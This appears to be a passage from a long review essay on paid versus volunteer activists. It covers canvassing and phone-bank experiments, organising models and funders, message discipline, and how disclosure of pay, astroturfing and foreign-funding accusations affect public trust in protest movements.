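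A later study by the same researchers makes the free-riding explanation less convincing. If people cut back because their own effort will make less difference, the amount they canvass should also depend on how effective they think canvassing is. In Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2025), *Political Activists are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives*, 1,184 of the party's activists estimated how many of 100 non-voters a canvasser could persuade to vote. Half then learned that the true figure was about 16. Those who had guessed too low did no more canvassing, and those who had guessed too high did no less. Telling a different group of activists that canvassing had helped party leaders' careers also had no clear effect.

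The later study could have missed small effects, and activists received the information about persuasion only two weeks before the election, when many may already have made their plans. But the two results are consistent if people canvass partly out of duty, an explanation neither experiment tested. Someone may feel she has to do her share, and think that share is smaller when more people are helping, without calculating how many votes she will win.

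The experiments are only indirect evidence about paid colleagues, because supporters learned about other party members' plans to canvass but nothing about pay. Canvassers can also easily do each other's work, while an organiser often does something different, such as drawing up the maps and finding everyone a partner. That makes a volunteer's evening easier and could lead her to do more. But pay could cause resentment that another volunteer's effort would not. *My 'Grassroots' Identity Crisis* says some groups keep salaries very low so that volunteers don't ask why they are doing the same work for nothing.

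### Training volunteers to lead

How an organiser uses her paid hours may therefore matter more than how many she has. In a 2014 book based on chapters of two American organisations, one of doctors and one of climate activists, the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguished mobilising from organising. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015), a collection of essays about Han's book of the same title, explains the distinction. Mobilising means getting people who already want to act to do something, such as sign a petition or come to a rally. Organising means developing people's motivation and skills so that they can take on more and lead others. Han also described "lone wolves", who do neither and rely on their own expertise, for example by writing a legal brief.

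A paid activist can take any of these approaches. Suppose Leila's chapter wants to meet its member of parliament. As a lone wolf, she would write the briefing and go by herself. As a mobiliser, she would ask 50 people to send the MP an email she had written. As an organiser, she would help two newer members prepare the briefing and lead the meeting, then talk with them about how it went. Preparing them might take three evenings when doing it herself would take one, and the meeting might go less well, but they might manage the next one without her.

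In one of the essays, Joy Cushman, who worked for PICO, a network of community organisations, explains that mobilisers try to make taking part as easy as possible, while organisers give people more responsibility than they can yet handle and then coach them until they can. According to Cushman, Han found that leaders tended to add organising to mobilising when they had more work than they could do alone or suddenly had more volunteers than they could direct. Money can remove the first pressure. An unpaid chapter leader with too much to do has to train somebody to help, but if a stipend lets her do all the work herself, she may never train anyone.

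Han thought that large movements needed both approaches, since organising is too slow to draw a crowd at short notice. Leaders' beliefs about their volunteers and the stories they told about past victories influenced which approach they chose. This makes the effect of organising hard to isolate, because a leader who trusts her volunteers may keep them for that reason, whatever method she uses. Cushman suspected that most members of the two organisations were white and fairly well off, so the same methods might work differently elsewhere.

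In the "snowflake" model, a paid organiser trains a few volunteer leaders, who each build and run a team. Some team members later start teams of their own. The model is named after the shape of its diagram, in which branches lead out from the centre and smaller branches lead out from those.

Suppose Leila has 36 volunteers and each needs half an hour of attention a week. Looking after everyone herself takes her 18 hours a week. In a snowflake, she might train six of them to lead teams of five and spend an hour a week with each leader, which takes her six hours. Each leader then spends two and a half hours a week with her team. If Leila's stipend ends, six people know how to run a team.

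The snowflake takes 21 hours in total instead of 18, and 15 of them are unpaid. It works only if six people will accept that burden, and it may exhaust them if nobody shares it. Paying all six leaders a stipend would solve this for a while, but the chapter would lose every paid leader at once when the money ran out.

Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign is the best-known example of the snowflake model. Cushman credits the campaign's two million organised volunteers, more than its data and digital tools, with changing what was possible in American elections. But a popular presidential candidate will attract volunteers under almost any structure, so the campaign can't show how well the model would work for a small group with an obscure demand.

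### Funders, and what happens when a grant ends

Organisers need paying, and funders can change a movement by choosing which groups to support, even if no group changes its position. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert argued in 1986 that foundations and other wealthy supporters responded to the American civil rights movement by funding its moderate, professional organisations rather than its more radical local groups. In their view, this made the movement as a whole more moderate and weakened volunteer activism.

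Suppose a movement's moderate groups employ ten people and its radical groups employ another ten. A foundation then pays for twenty more staff, all in the moderate groups. The radicals' share of the movement's staff falls from a half to a quarter, although no group has changed its demands to please the foundation. This influence is hard to see from inside any one group, because the moderates can truthfully say they would have held the same views without the grant.

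Holland quotes Jenkins and Eckert's finding that the funded professional organisations often followed up effectively on victories the grassroots movement had won. Critics of the Freeze thought that donors close to the Democratic Party had used their money to encourage it to moderate its demands and put less effort into local activism. Kleidman gave this some weight, but pointed out that outside money had also paid for the national office's help to chapters.

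Outside money can also allow a national office to take less from its chapters. SANE and the Freeze could let chapters keep most of what they raised because outside donors funded the national offices. That helped the chapters grow but left the national offices with little other income. SANE's donations stopped almost completely after governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and the Freeze lost most of its foundation money after Reagan's re-election in 1984.

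When the Emergency Peace Campaign closed its national office, all of its chapters closed too. A handful of SANE's chapters carried on with volunteers. Many of the Freeze's chapters survived, and some even gained volunteers and paid staff while the national office was shrinking. Kleidman attributes the difference to the Freeze's members having worked together locally for years, whereas most people in the Emergency Peace Campaign's chapters had dealt only with the national office. A chapter whose members know one another only through a paid organiser may be as vulnerable as the Campaign's chapters were when the organiser's stipend ends.

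But the Freeze's chapters also had a cause that still mattered to people, and it is usually hard to separate the reasons a group survives. In *American Peace Movement Organizations*, Colwell and Bond surveyed peace groups in 1988 and again in 1992 and recorded a major decline. Most of the groups in the first survey were small and had very little money. But the Cold War ended between the two surveys, and many groups might have closed regardless of how they were funded.

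Comparisons of groups with and without staff are also hard to interpret because a head office may send organisers to its most promising chapters, which would probably have lasted anyway, or to those closest to collapse. Groups that can afford staff also tend to have more money and better connections. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, observed that researchers had done little systematic work on how the trend towards professional staff affects whether groups survive.

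In Knoxville, losing staff led to losing money. The group's first organiser had left by 1987, and after a troubled period with several replacements, nobody who remained knew how to win grants. The budget fell from more than $50,000 to less than $9,000. The group had no paid staff for almost a year from late 1989. A few committed volunteers held it together but didn't have the resources to start new campaigns.

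## Do paid campaigners stay on message better than volunteers?

A campaign's leaders can't speak to every voter, so they rely on activists who have their own views and whom they seldom hear. *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025) notes that in the last days of the 2012 American presidential election, Barack Obama's campaign boasted that its volunteers had completed 125 million phone calls and door knocks. Nobody could have listened to more than a tiny fraction of them. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, because the agents, here the activists, may prefer to say something other than what the principal, here the leadership, wants said.

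Leaders can stop paying a campaigner who departs from the message. How much this deters her depends on what she would lose and how likely they are to find out. Suppose Nadia receives a stipend of £300 a month from a campaign for a 20 mph speed limit, with ten months left to run, and is tempted to tell residents that the town should ban cars altogether. If there is a 2 percent chance that the organisers will hear about it and end her stipend, she risks losing £3,000, so speaking her mind costs her £60 on average. She will keep to the agreed demand only if saying what she thinks is worth less than that to her. The cost is lower if she could easily replace the stipend with a few shifts in a shop.

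Volunteers also have something to lose. If most of Nadia's friends are in the chapter, having to leave it might hurt her more than losing £3,000. Whether or not they pay her, the organisers can improve their chance of finding out if she goes off message, for example by sending her out with a partner. If that chance is 20 percent, the risk of losing the £3,000 stipend amounts to an expected loss of £600.

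Pay may also change who does the canvassing. Someone who takes the job for the money may have no strong opinions to add, and may recite the script faithfully but without conviction. A volunteer who joined because she cares is more likely to have her own version of the argument.

Canvassers can also stick to the script without persuading anyone. One who ignores it may win a resident over with a story about a near miss outside the school, then insult a councillor online and lose the campaign a meeting. Researchers usually measure persuasion or turnout, because surveys and voting records make these easy to count, and they rarely record what canvassers say. None of the studies below compares how often paid and unpaid activists leave the script or embarrass their group.

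### What campaign managers worry about

Campaign managers seem less worried about volunteers going off message than the theory would suggest. A campaign with that worry should prefer moderate volunteers, who would be comfortable repeating the cautious things candidates tell undecided voters. In *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems*, Chewning, Green and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference by interviewing campaign staff and running two experiments, one of which tested how real campaigns responded to people offering to volunteer.

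In one study, campaigns slightly preferred volunteers who shared the candidate's views, because staff took this as a sign that someone would be enthusiastic and work hard. The preference faded when staff had better evidence of commitment, and it did not appear in real recruitment. Campaigns worried more that volunteers would neglect the work than that they would say the wrong thing.

The managers could be wrong, since they hear so few of the conversations. An election campaign can also survive some eccentric doorstep conversations more easily than a small group known for a single unpopular demand.

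### Obama's campaign workers and the voters they spoke to

The best-known evidence that campaigns should worry comes from Enos and Hersh's *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (2015). Democratic campaign workers used a website to look up voters' contact details. From June 2012 until election day, the researchers invited one in every hundred workers who did so to fill in a short questionnaire. Enos and Hersh's *Ground Campaign Project* reports that nearly 4,000 staff, interns and volunteers took part, including some working on other Democratic campaigns.

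Enos and Hersh concluded that the people talking to swing voters for Obama were demographically unrepresentative and ideologically extreme. They cared about unusual issues and misunderstood which ones mattered to the voters. Pacific Standard's *When Campaign Volunteers Do More Harm Than Good* describes them as somewhat wealthier, whiter, better educated and more liberal than the electorate. Many also worked far from home. The campaign might send a volunteer from Berkeley to Colorado, where she knows nobody, because California votes Democratic anyway.

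The workers were also too optimistic. In Florida, more than 400 of them estimated how the state would vote, and they put Obama's lead about eight points higher than the polls did. But their estimates rose and fell at much the same times as the polls, so they were still picking up changes in what voters thought.

Enos and Hersh found little sign that the campaign controlled its workers well enough to make up for these differences. This finding, like the others, describes campaign workers as a whole, so it doesn't show whether paid staff were closer to the voters than volunteers were, or stayed on message better.

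The survey also measured what workers believed, which may differ from what they said to voters. A volunteer whose own priority is climate policy can still follow a script about health care when she talks to a pensioner. The sample may have included too few casual volunteers. Early in 2012 most states printed call sheets for their volunteers, who could spend an evening on the phone without opening the website. If that was still common in the summer, the researchers would have reached mainly staff and the keenest volunteers.

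Seth Masket, the political scientist who wrote the Pacific Standard article, thought the mismatch probably did little damage. Canvassing moves the vote by a point or two at most, and Republican activists probably differ just as much from the voters they talk to.

Demographic gaps between canvassers and voters may matter little for persuasion. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight American experiments with 6,139 people. Six of the experiments tested canvassing on transgender rights, immigration or abortion, including deep canvassing, which uses long, non-judgemental conversations. On average, the canvassing shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was only 0.007 standard deviations larger when the canvasser and voter were of the same race, a difference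 that could easily be due to chance. Sharing a gender or being close in age made no clear difference either. The analysis did not compare paid and unpaid canvassers, so it bears on Enos and Hersh's concern about demographic gaps but not on the effect of pay.

### How volunteers carried a script

The Obama campaign tested its volunteers in early 2012. It selected 750,000 registered voters in 19 states, paired those who were similar, and randomly chose one person in each pair to receive a call. In about a month, volunteers tried roughly 345,000 numbers and completed nearly 55,000 calls. A few days after each attempt, survey firms that knew nothing about the experiment phoned people from both groups.

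Nickerson estimates that a completed call raised Obama's share among people who named a candidate by about five percentage points, give or take about four. Six to ten weeks later the estimate was still five points, but far fewer people answered that survey, and a gap of that size could have arisen by chance. After twelve weeks there was no sign of an effect. Only about 9 percent of those phoned answered the first survey, so the results apply to people willing to talk to strangers on the phone.

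The campaign let anyone who turned up make calls, and controlled the message through preparation and supervision. Its messaging director wrote the script with trainers and field organisers. The script included short, polite answers to false claims about Obama and instructions on when to end a conversation. The trainers then travelled from state to state practising it with volunteers, and paid staff taught those who missed the sessions. Staff supervised the callers through volunteer team leaders, as in the snowflake model.

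The campaign also suggested that volunteers tick the points they believed in most firmly and read out only those. This narrows the gap between what the leaders want said and what the activist wants to say. Nadia might talk about children walking to school and leave out the parts of her campaign's case that she finds timid. The message becomes less uniform, but the leaders still decide which points are on the list.

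Nickerson says that callers largely stuck to the script, but he gives no figure for how often they left it and can't rule out that some attacked Obama's opponent, Mitt Romney. He also says the script never mentioned the Republicans, yet the sample he reprints criticises the plans of "our opponents" on tax and health care. So it is unclear exactly what voters heard. Nickerson leaves open whether the approved talking points persuaded them or a friendly conversation would have worked anyway.

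He calls the experiment a strong refutation of the idea that Obama's volunteers were poor advocates. The experiment is good evidence that volunteers can persuade people who are less liberal than they are. But the callers were slightly older and more experienced than the volunteers who joined in the autumn. The experiment also compared a volunteer's call with no call, so it doesn't show whether a paid caller using the same script would have done better or worse.

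### Paid and volunteer phone banks

The main comparison of paid and unpaid callers concerns turnout. Early field experiments found that calls from volunteers got more people to vote, while calls from commercial phone banks had no effect. In *Quality Is Job One*, Nickerson (2007) argued that the difference lay in the quality of the calls, meaning their pace, timing and message, and how much they let the listener take part.

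A field experiment during the 2002 congressional elections ran professional and volunteer phone banks at the same time, with more than 100,000 people assigned at random. The results did not match earlier findings. Professional calls were more likely to raise turnout when callers used an interactive script and spoke at an easy pace, pausing briefly for the listener to respond. Volunteer calls lost their effect when they were less conversational.

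These results fit Nickerson's in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout* (2006). He studied eight non-partisan campaigns run by volunteers and argued that even brief calls could raise turnout if they were personal enough.

The quality of a call might matter more than whether the caller is paid. If a caller asks when someone plans to vote and waits for a reply, the listener has to think about it. A caller hurrying through a list may not wait, whether she is a volunteer who wants to go home or an employee with a quota. Paying per completed call would make this worse because it rewards speed. A group that pays by the hour and listens to some of the calls could avoid the problem.

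The 2002 experiment doesn't rule out an effect of pay, because professional and volunteer phone banks also differ in whom they attract, how they train callers and how much practice callers get. Turnout is also a poor measure of message discipline, since a caller could forget half her script and still remind somebody to vote.

### The same people with and without pay

Rau, Samek and Zhurakhovska (2022), in *Do I care if you are paid?*, came closer to varying only the pay. They trained 17 students to collect donations door to door for a charity in Madison, Wisconsin, that tutors teenagers from low-income families. Each workday, every student covered four routes of 25 houses, two paid at $25 per route and two unpaid. Coin tosses decided the order, and everyone followed a full script.

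On routes where the students didn't say whether they were being paid, 487 households opened the door, and the students raised about as much when working for pay as when working for free. Since the same students did both, the result can't be due to pay attracting different people.

For the same reason, the study can't show what kind of people a paid job might attract. The unpaid routes weren't quite like ordinary volunteering, because each student knew they would earn $50 that day. The students recorded who opened the door and how much that person gave, but not what they themselves said. Equal donations are consistent with students staying on message equally well on paid and unpaid routes, but don't show that they did.

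Other experiments suggest that paying persuaders can make them less convincing. Barasch, Berman and Small (2016) found in *When Payment Undermines the Pitch* that people offered a personal incentive to raise money seemed less sincere and persuaded fewer people to donate. In one study, college students recorded video appeals for community-service organisations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Paying Do-Gooders Makes Them Less Persuasive*. The researchers suspected that people find it harder to act sincerely when they also benefit from helping others.

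When the researchers offered to match whatever an advocate raised for the cause, she did as well as someone with no incentive. A reward therefore seems to do harm when it looks selfish. The students in Madison may have escaped this effect because a full script left them less room to show how they felt, but this is a guess.

In an Italian trial, paid canvassers carried out a campaign's plan more faithfully than its candidates, the people who cared most about it. The campaign was for a local list with no party affiliation in a medium-sized northern city's 2014 municipal elections. Addresses were randomly assigned a visit from two of the list's candidates, a visit from two paid canvassers, or no visit. J-PAL calls the canvassers volunteers, although they were paid. They visited every address assigned to them, while the candidates visited only 70 percent of theirs. The canvassers raised turnout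 by 1.8 percentage points, from 74.7 percent, and the candidates had no effect on it.

Without being told to, the canvassers also concentrated on getting people to vote, while the candidates tried to persuade them. If a campaign doesn't settle on a message, whoever knocks on the door chooses it. The candidates may have been less thorough because they also had an election to fight and had less time. With no unpaid canvassers for comparison, the trial can't show that pay made the canvassers more thorough.

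### Other ways to control the message

Groups can also keep campaigners on message with training, codes of conduct, rules about who may speak to the press, and control over their name. No trial described here tests pay against any of these, so any comparison must rest mostly on how each one works.

Training has the most evidence behind it. The Obama experiment shows that a campaign can prepare thousands of volunteers to deliver a message that changes minds, and the 2002 phone banks suggest that how people conduct a call matters more than whether they are paid. Unlike a sanction, training also helps activists who want to stay on message but don't know how to answer a difficult question. Its main weakness is that the investment is lost when people leave, which makes it expensive for groups whose canvassers stay only a few weeks.

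A code of conduct covers behaviour that a script doesn't, such as harassing an official or speaking for the group while drunk. Someone has to enforce it, and the usual penalty for a volunteer is exclusion. If the group pays a stipend, it can end that first as a milder penalty. Without a code, however, stopping someone's money may look like punishment for an unpopular opinion.

A paid activist may also have more reason to hide a mistake. If she misquotes a safety statistic in a radio interview, admitting it could put her income at risk, while a volunteer would risk only embarrassment. A group that wants to correct errors quickly may need to promise that honest mistakes won't affect stipends.

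Rules about spokespeople work by reducing the number of people who speak for the group. If a chapter has 40 members but lets only three speak to journalists, its leaders can train those three thoroughly and listen to all their broadcast interviews. Pay then matters less, because leaders can check directly whether the three stay on message. These rules don't affect what campaigners say on doorsteps, and they can't stop a reporter from interviewing someone in the crowd at a march.

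A national group that controls the name its chapters use can act against a whole chapter, as PauseAI can through its charter and brand licence. This power doesn't depend on paying anyone, so it also covers chapters that raise their own money. But taking away the name punishes every member for what one of them did, and by then the public may already blame the national group. Control of the name can also reduce chapters' independence, as SANE's charter rule did.

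Conduct that damages a group is especially hard to study because it is rare. Suppose one volunteer in 500 seriously embarrasses her group each year, and paying people would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a study would need to follow about 23,500 paid activists and as many volunteers for a year. Most movements are far too small for that, so a group has to decide how to handle the risk without knowing whether pay reduces it.

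Strict control can also drive volunteers away. *Making Room for Volunteers*, an article in a magazine for campaign professionals, argues that volunteers understand politics differently from staff. If a campaign ignores this and cares only about winning, most volunteers will gradually leave, and staff and hired workers will have to make the calls and visits. The campaign may then be less effective than one that tolerates some inconsistency. Campaigns can give volunteers some say without giving up the message by letting them choose from a list of approved points, as Obama's callers did.

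## Do people trust activists less when they learn who pays?

Keeping to an agreed message helps only if people believe the messenger, and they may wonder why she is there. The sociologist Charles Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, argued that movements impress people by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens. United protesters show that they agree on what they want, for example by carrying the same banners. The number of protesters indicates how many people care. Committed protesters show how much they care by continuing even when they have to make sacrifices.

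Payment can make people doubt how committed activists are and how much support their cause has. If passers-by hear that Rosa, who stands outside the town hall every Friday, even in the rain, receives £300 a month, they may wonder whether she would come without it. Payment also makes it harder to judge support from the size of a crowd. If one supporter in 1,000 usually turns out for a march, 5,000 marchers suggest that the cause has five million supporters. If free coaches and a day's pay bring out one in 100, the same crowd suggests only 500,000.

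Most groups that pay activists pay a few organisers, not the crowd. Ten paid organisers make up 0.2 percent of a march of 5,000, and we can learn almost nothing from their pay about why everyone else came. But onlookers rarely know who is paid, so they may assume that what they hear about one activist is true of all of them.

### Which qualities impress politicians?

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested Tilly's idea on politicians, the people protesters most want to influence. In spring 2015, researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians, 65 percent of those they had contacted and nearly all members of the national or a regional parliament. Each watched two fictional television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a fairer asylum system. The main demand stayed the same, but the reports varied in how worthy, united, numerous and committed the marchers seemed.

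After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much attention the protest deserved, how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it. The table shows how many points the stronger version of each quality added. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Quality | Weaker version | Stronger version | Attention | Agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
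| Worthiness | Broken windows and arrests | A calm march | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Unity | Some marchers demand peace in Syria instead | Everyone makes one demand | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Numbers | About 500 people | More than 5,000 people | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, with another planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

These effects are modest. Agreement averaged 6.4 for marchers who were strong on all four qualities and 5.3 for those who were weak on all four. The politicians' existing views mattered much more. The estimated agreement score was 8.6 for the politician most sympathetic to asylum seekers and 2.4 for the least sympathetic.

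Commitment had no significant effect on any of the ratings, but the estimates for commitment and numbers are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The weaker version of commitment was also mild. It showed a marcher standing around smoking with his hands in his pockets, and said that no further protest was planned. None of the reports mentioned payment, so the result doesn't show whether politicians would mind learning that activists are paid. They might react more strongly to marchers who had come for money.

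How much the size of a protest matters is also not settled. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* describes a later experiment with 1,003 local politicians, who responded most to peaceful protests. Size mainly affected whether they would put the issue on their party's agenda. If this holds more widely, a politician who thinks organisers paid some of the crowd may still take its demands seriously if the protest is peaceful.

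The same qualities seem to matter to the public. Wouters (2019) argued in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* that they help protesters win support from ordinary citizens, especially when the protesters are also diverse. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* reports three online experiments on what makes bystanders willing to join a movement. People who rated a movement highly on Tilly's qualities also tended to see it as legitimate and effective. If payment makes activists look less committed, their movement could lose recruits as well as political support.

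### Pay, funders and secrecy

Someone may object to "paid activists" for three different reasons. She may doubt their motives because they are paid, dislike the person or company paying them, or dislike that they hid the payment from her.

Each of these objections can arise without the others. If Rosa's stipend comes from members' subscriptions and the group publishes it on its website, people can object only to the payment itself. If unpaid volunteers hand out leaflets that openly carry an oil company's logo, people can object to the funder but not to payment or secrecy. If a residents' group conceals that a property developer wrote and printed its leaflets, people can object to the developer and the secrecy even though the group's volunteers are unpaid.

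The last case is astroturfing, which depends on hiding the sponsor. A group that openly pays its activists is therefore not astroturfing, but a group that hides its sponsor can be, even if none of its activists are paid.

A Swiss case combined all three objections. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) describes a campaign before a 2013 referendum on banning large joining and leaving payments for company bosses. Economiesuisse, the main Swiss business lobby, spent eight million francs opposing the ban. A few weeks before the vote, a student job agency advertised at the University of Zurich for people to pose as "critical citizens", open email accounts under unsuspicious names and argue against the ban in online comments.

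The job agency was working for the public relations firm that ran Economiesuisse's campaign. Economiesuisse denied any involvement. A co-owner of the firm and the head of the job agency said they had hired the students on their own initiative.

### Hired students and open allies

Lock and Seele turned this case into an experiment with business students at a German university. They set it in an imaginary country called Ikmania and wrote two versions. In one, an agency hired students to pose as concerned citizens, as in Zurich. In the other, a business students' association that already opposed the ban openly worked with the business lobby to run a website, give interviews and write to newspapers.

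The 82 students who gave usable answers rated the lobby from 1 to 7. Trust in it averaged 2.82 when the agency had hired students and 3.58 when the alliance was open. This difference is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but with so few participants the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.2 points. Participants also rated the lobby as less authentic when the agency had hired students (3.30 against 3.74), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

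The lobby spent the same eight million in both versions, so the difference in trust wasn't simply a reaction to a rich sponsor. But the hired students were paid, used false names and worked for a campaign whose sponsor denied everything. Any of these could have lowered trust, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The false names and the denial seem likely to explain much of the difference, since many students have part-time jobs and would hardly be shocked that others do. Participants also rated the lobby, not the people it hired, so the results don't show what they thought of the paid students.

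Even the open alliance scored below the midpoint of 4 for trust, perhaps because participants disliked business lobbies or suspected political campaigns in general. Participants who thought such campaigns were common trusted the lobby less in both versions. They may have learned from real scandals to distrust campaigns, or they may just have been more cynical.

Lock and Seele worried that astroturfing makes people suspicious of real grassroots groups too, but their experiment did not test this. Walker and Le tested it in *Poisoning the Well* and found that exposing a front group lowered trust in advocacy groups in general. This gives activists a reason to care how other groups in their movement handle money, because an honest group may lose trust when another is caught concealing a sponsor.

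### Accusations of foreign help

Governments often accuse protesters of working for a foreign power. In *Muddying the Waters*, Chow and Levin (2025) tested how such accusations affect public opinion, with 2,563 American adults in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadian adults in spring 2021. Everyone read about an imaginary protest by 5,000 people against a planned oil pipeline near a community's water supply.

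About two thirds then read that their country's intelligence agencies were either 75 or 100 percent certain that foreign agents had helped the protest's leaders. The agents were from Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway, and they provided either money or training. According to the agencies, they hoped to sabotage American or Canadian fuel production to benefit their own country's companies. The remaining third read that nobody had interfered.

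In both countries, the accusation reduced the share of people who thought the government should give in to the protesters by about six percentage points. It raised the share who wanted the police to arrest the protesters by about eight points in the United States and eleven in Canada.

These figures may exaggerate the effect of an accusation. Chow and Levin compared protesters accused of foreign links with protesters the text explicitly cleared of such links. In real life, people who hear no accusation rarely hear that reassurance either. Few accusations are as credible as a joint intelligence report, and a politician who offered no evidence would probably persuade fewer people.

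Respondents reacted about as badly to training as to money. Their reaction also didn't clearly depend on which country had helped or whether the help began before or after the protests. They seem to have objected to any involvement by a foreign power. Respondents were never told that individual protesters had been paid, but some assumed it. One Canadian dismissed the protest as "just a make work project financed by the Saudi government".

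Chow and Levin estimated that doubts about the protesters' commitment explained only 15 to 18 percent of the fall in support for concessions and 6 to 9 percent of the rise in support for arrests. These estimates are uncertain, because people who had already turned against the protesters may have rated them as less committed for that reason. Among Americans, worries about the country's energy supply also explained part of the backlash. A stipend from local members would not raise such worries about national security.

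### Why sympathisers turned against the protesters

People who already cared about the environment reacted more strongly. The accusation raised support for arrests by about 4 points among Americans at the 20th percentile of environmental concern and by about 12 points among those at the 80th. The difference was smaller in Canada, where the effect rose from about 11 points to 14. Chow and Levin suggest that environmentalists felt betrayed by protesters who did not seem to believe in the cause.

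Another possible explanation is that environmentalists had more goodwill to lose. Someone who already wants the police to arrest pipeline protesters can't become much more hostile when she hears about foreign money. Chow and Levin had not planned this comparison when they registered the Canadian study, so it needs confirmation. The finding still matters to movements, because they recruit most of their volunteers and small donors from sympathisers.

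The accusation turned people against the protesters but did not clearly change their views on pipelines or fracking. A group that loses public trust over its funding may therefore harm itself more than its cause, though the cause could also suffer if it later needs trusted campaigners.

Chow told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that protesters "really should be careful about taking foreign money". This is sensible advice about secret help from a hostile government, but it is less clear how far it applies to ordinary international campaigning. The experiment did not test anything like an American donor openly supporting a British chapter.

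### Distrusting the messenger but believing the message

A 2011 experiment by Cho and colleagues, which Lock and Seele cite, seems to contradict these results. Participants read websites about global warming. Those who used astroturf sites became less certain about its causes, and about humans' part in it, than those who used grassroots sites. Disclosing who funded a site made no significant difference.

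Lock and Seele asked whether people trusted an organisation, while Cho and colleagues asked what people believed about the climate, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A reader may distrust a group funded by an oil company and still come to share the doubts it raised. Similarly, Chow and Levin found that people turned against the protesters but not against the protesters' views on pipelines.

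The information also differed in strength. Readers can more easily overlook or forget a line naming a website's funder than a report that foreign agents are using protesters to sabotage the economy. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that disclosure has no effect.

The experiments also varied different combinations of pay, funder and secrecy:

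| Experiment | Did activists' pay vary? | Did the funder vary? | Did secrecy vary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and Seele | Yes | No | Yes | Less trust in the sponsor |
| Cho and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Astroturf sites made people less certain about the causes of global warming, whether or not the site named its funder |
| Chow and Levin | No | Yes | Yes | Less support for the protesters, no clear change in views on the issue |

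Trust and support fell in the two experiments in which people learned that somebody had hidden something. Secrecy may therefore do much of the harm, but the accusations in those experiments were also more serious in other ways. None of the experiments compared a stipend paid by members with the same stipend paid by a billionaire, although many groups have to choose between such sources.

### The missing test of pay alone

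No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have varied only whether an activist was paid while keeping the activist, her funder and her openness the same. So nobody can say with confidence how much trust, if any, an activist loses when people learn about a stipend she hasn't hidden.

The nearest evidence comes from charity fundraising, and most of it doesn't address whether people lose trust when they learn about pay. Barasch and colleagues attributed the weaker appeals of rewarded fundraisers to less sincere expression, which listeners can notice without knowing about the reward. An activist who spoke sincerely might avoid this problem but still lose trust when people learned about her stipend.

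Rau and colleagues found that collectors in Wisconsin raised about as much with pay as without it on routes where they didn't mention their pay. This result doesn't show how people respond when they know a collector is paid.

Telling people that activists are paid could help or hurt a group's credibility. A group that announces its stipends may look honest, and people may trust it more on other matters. But people have less reason to think an activist cares about the cause if they learn she is paid rather than a volunteer. The overall effect probably depends on the amount. Most people would see £300 a month as help with the bills, but £5,000 a month would look like a career.

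The effect of learning that an activist is paid may also depend on what the activist does. Few people expect a full-time researcher or office manager to work for free. They may feel differently about someone who stops them in the street and says she is an ordinary worried citizen. If she receives a stipend and doesn't mention it, they could reasonably feel misled, even if what she said about her worries was true.

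### The "paid protester" charge

Opponents of a protest often claim that the protesters were paid. When the Utah congressman Jason Chaffetz held a public meeting in early 2017, about 1,000 angry people filled the hall and more protested outside. HowStuffWorks' *Do Paid Protesters Really Exist?* reports that he called the turnout "more of a paid attempt to bully and intimidate" than a sign of his constituents' feelings. He gave no evidence and did not say who had paid.

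The charge that protesters were paid is useful to a politician under pressure because it discredits both their numbers and their commitment. If they came for money, a large crowd is no longer evidence that voters are angry, and the politician can ignore the protest. The charge is also easy to make and hard to disprove. To refute Chaffetz's one-sentence claim, his critics would have had to account for the motives of 1,000 strangers.

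Sometimes the charge distorts something true. Otpor, the student movement that opposed the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, received money and training from Western governments. Chow and Levin recount that his government put up posters showing Otpor activists with their pockets full of dollars. The posters suggested that activists were getting rich, though a grant to an organisation may be spent on leaflets and phone bills.

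A group with a few paid organisers can be misrepresented in the same way. An opponent can truthfully say that it pays activists and let listeners conclude that it pays the crowd. Volunteers may then have to defend payments they never received.

### Who believes it

In late October 2025, soon after large "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump, the polling company YouGov asked 1,086 American adults about protests in general. YouGov's *Democrats are more likely than Republicans to describe recent protests as peaceful* reports that 20 percent thought political protesters are often paid to take part, 22 percent thought this happened sometimes, 24 percent rarely and 19 percent never.

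Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to believe that protesters are paid. Among Republicans, 43 percent said that protesters are often paid, compared with 5 percent of Democrats. Only 3 percent of Republicans said that this never happens, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. And 52 percent of Republicans thought that most people at recent protests were professional political activists rather than ordinary people, compared with 6 percent of Democrats.

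The most visible protests at the time opposed a Republican president, so Republicans had more reason to dismiss them. Democrats might give similar answers about protests against a Democratic president. The poll also can't show that hearing the charge turned anyone against protesters. Someone who already dislikes a protest may find it comforting to think that the protesters don't mean it.

Only 1 percent of those polled said someone had paid them to protest, and another 5 percent said they knew someone who had been paid. One percent of this sample is about eleven people, few enough that careless or joking answers could account for the result. The poll also didn't define payment, so a salaried organiser and a student who received $20 to hold a sign could both have said yes.

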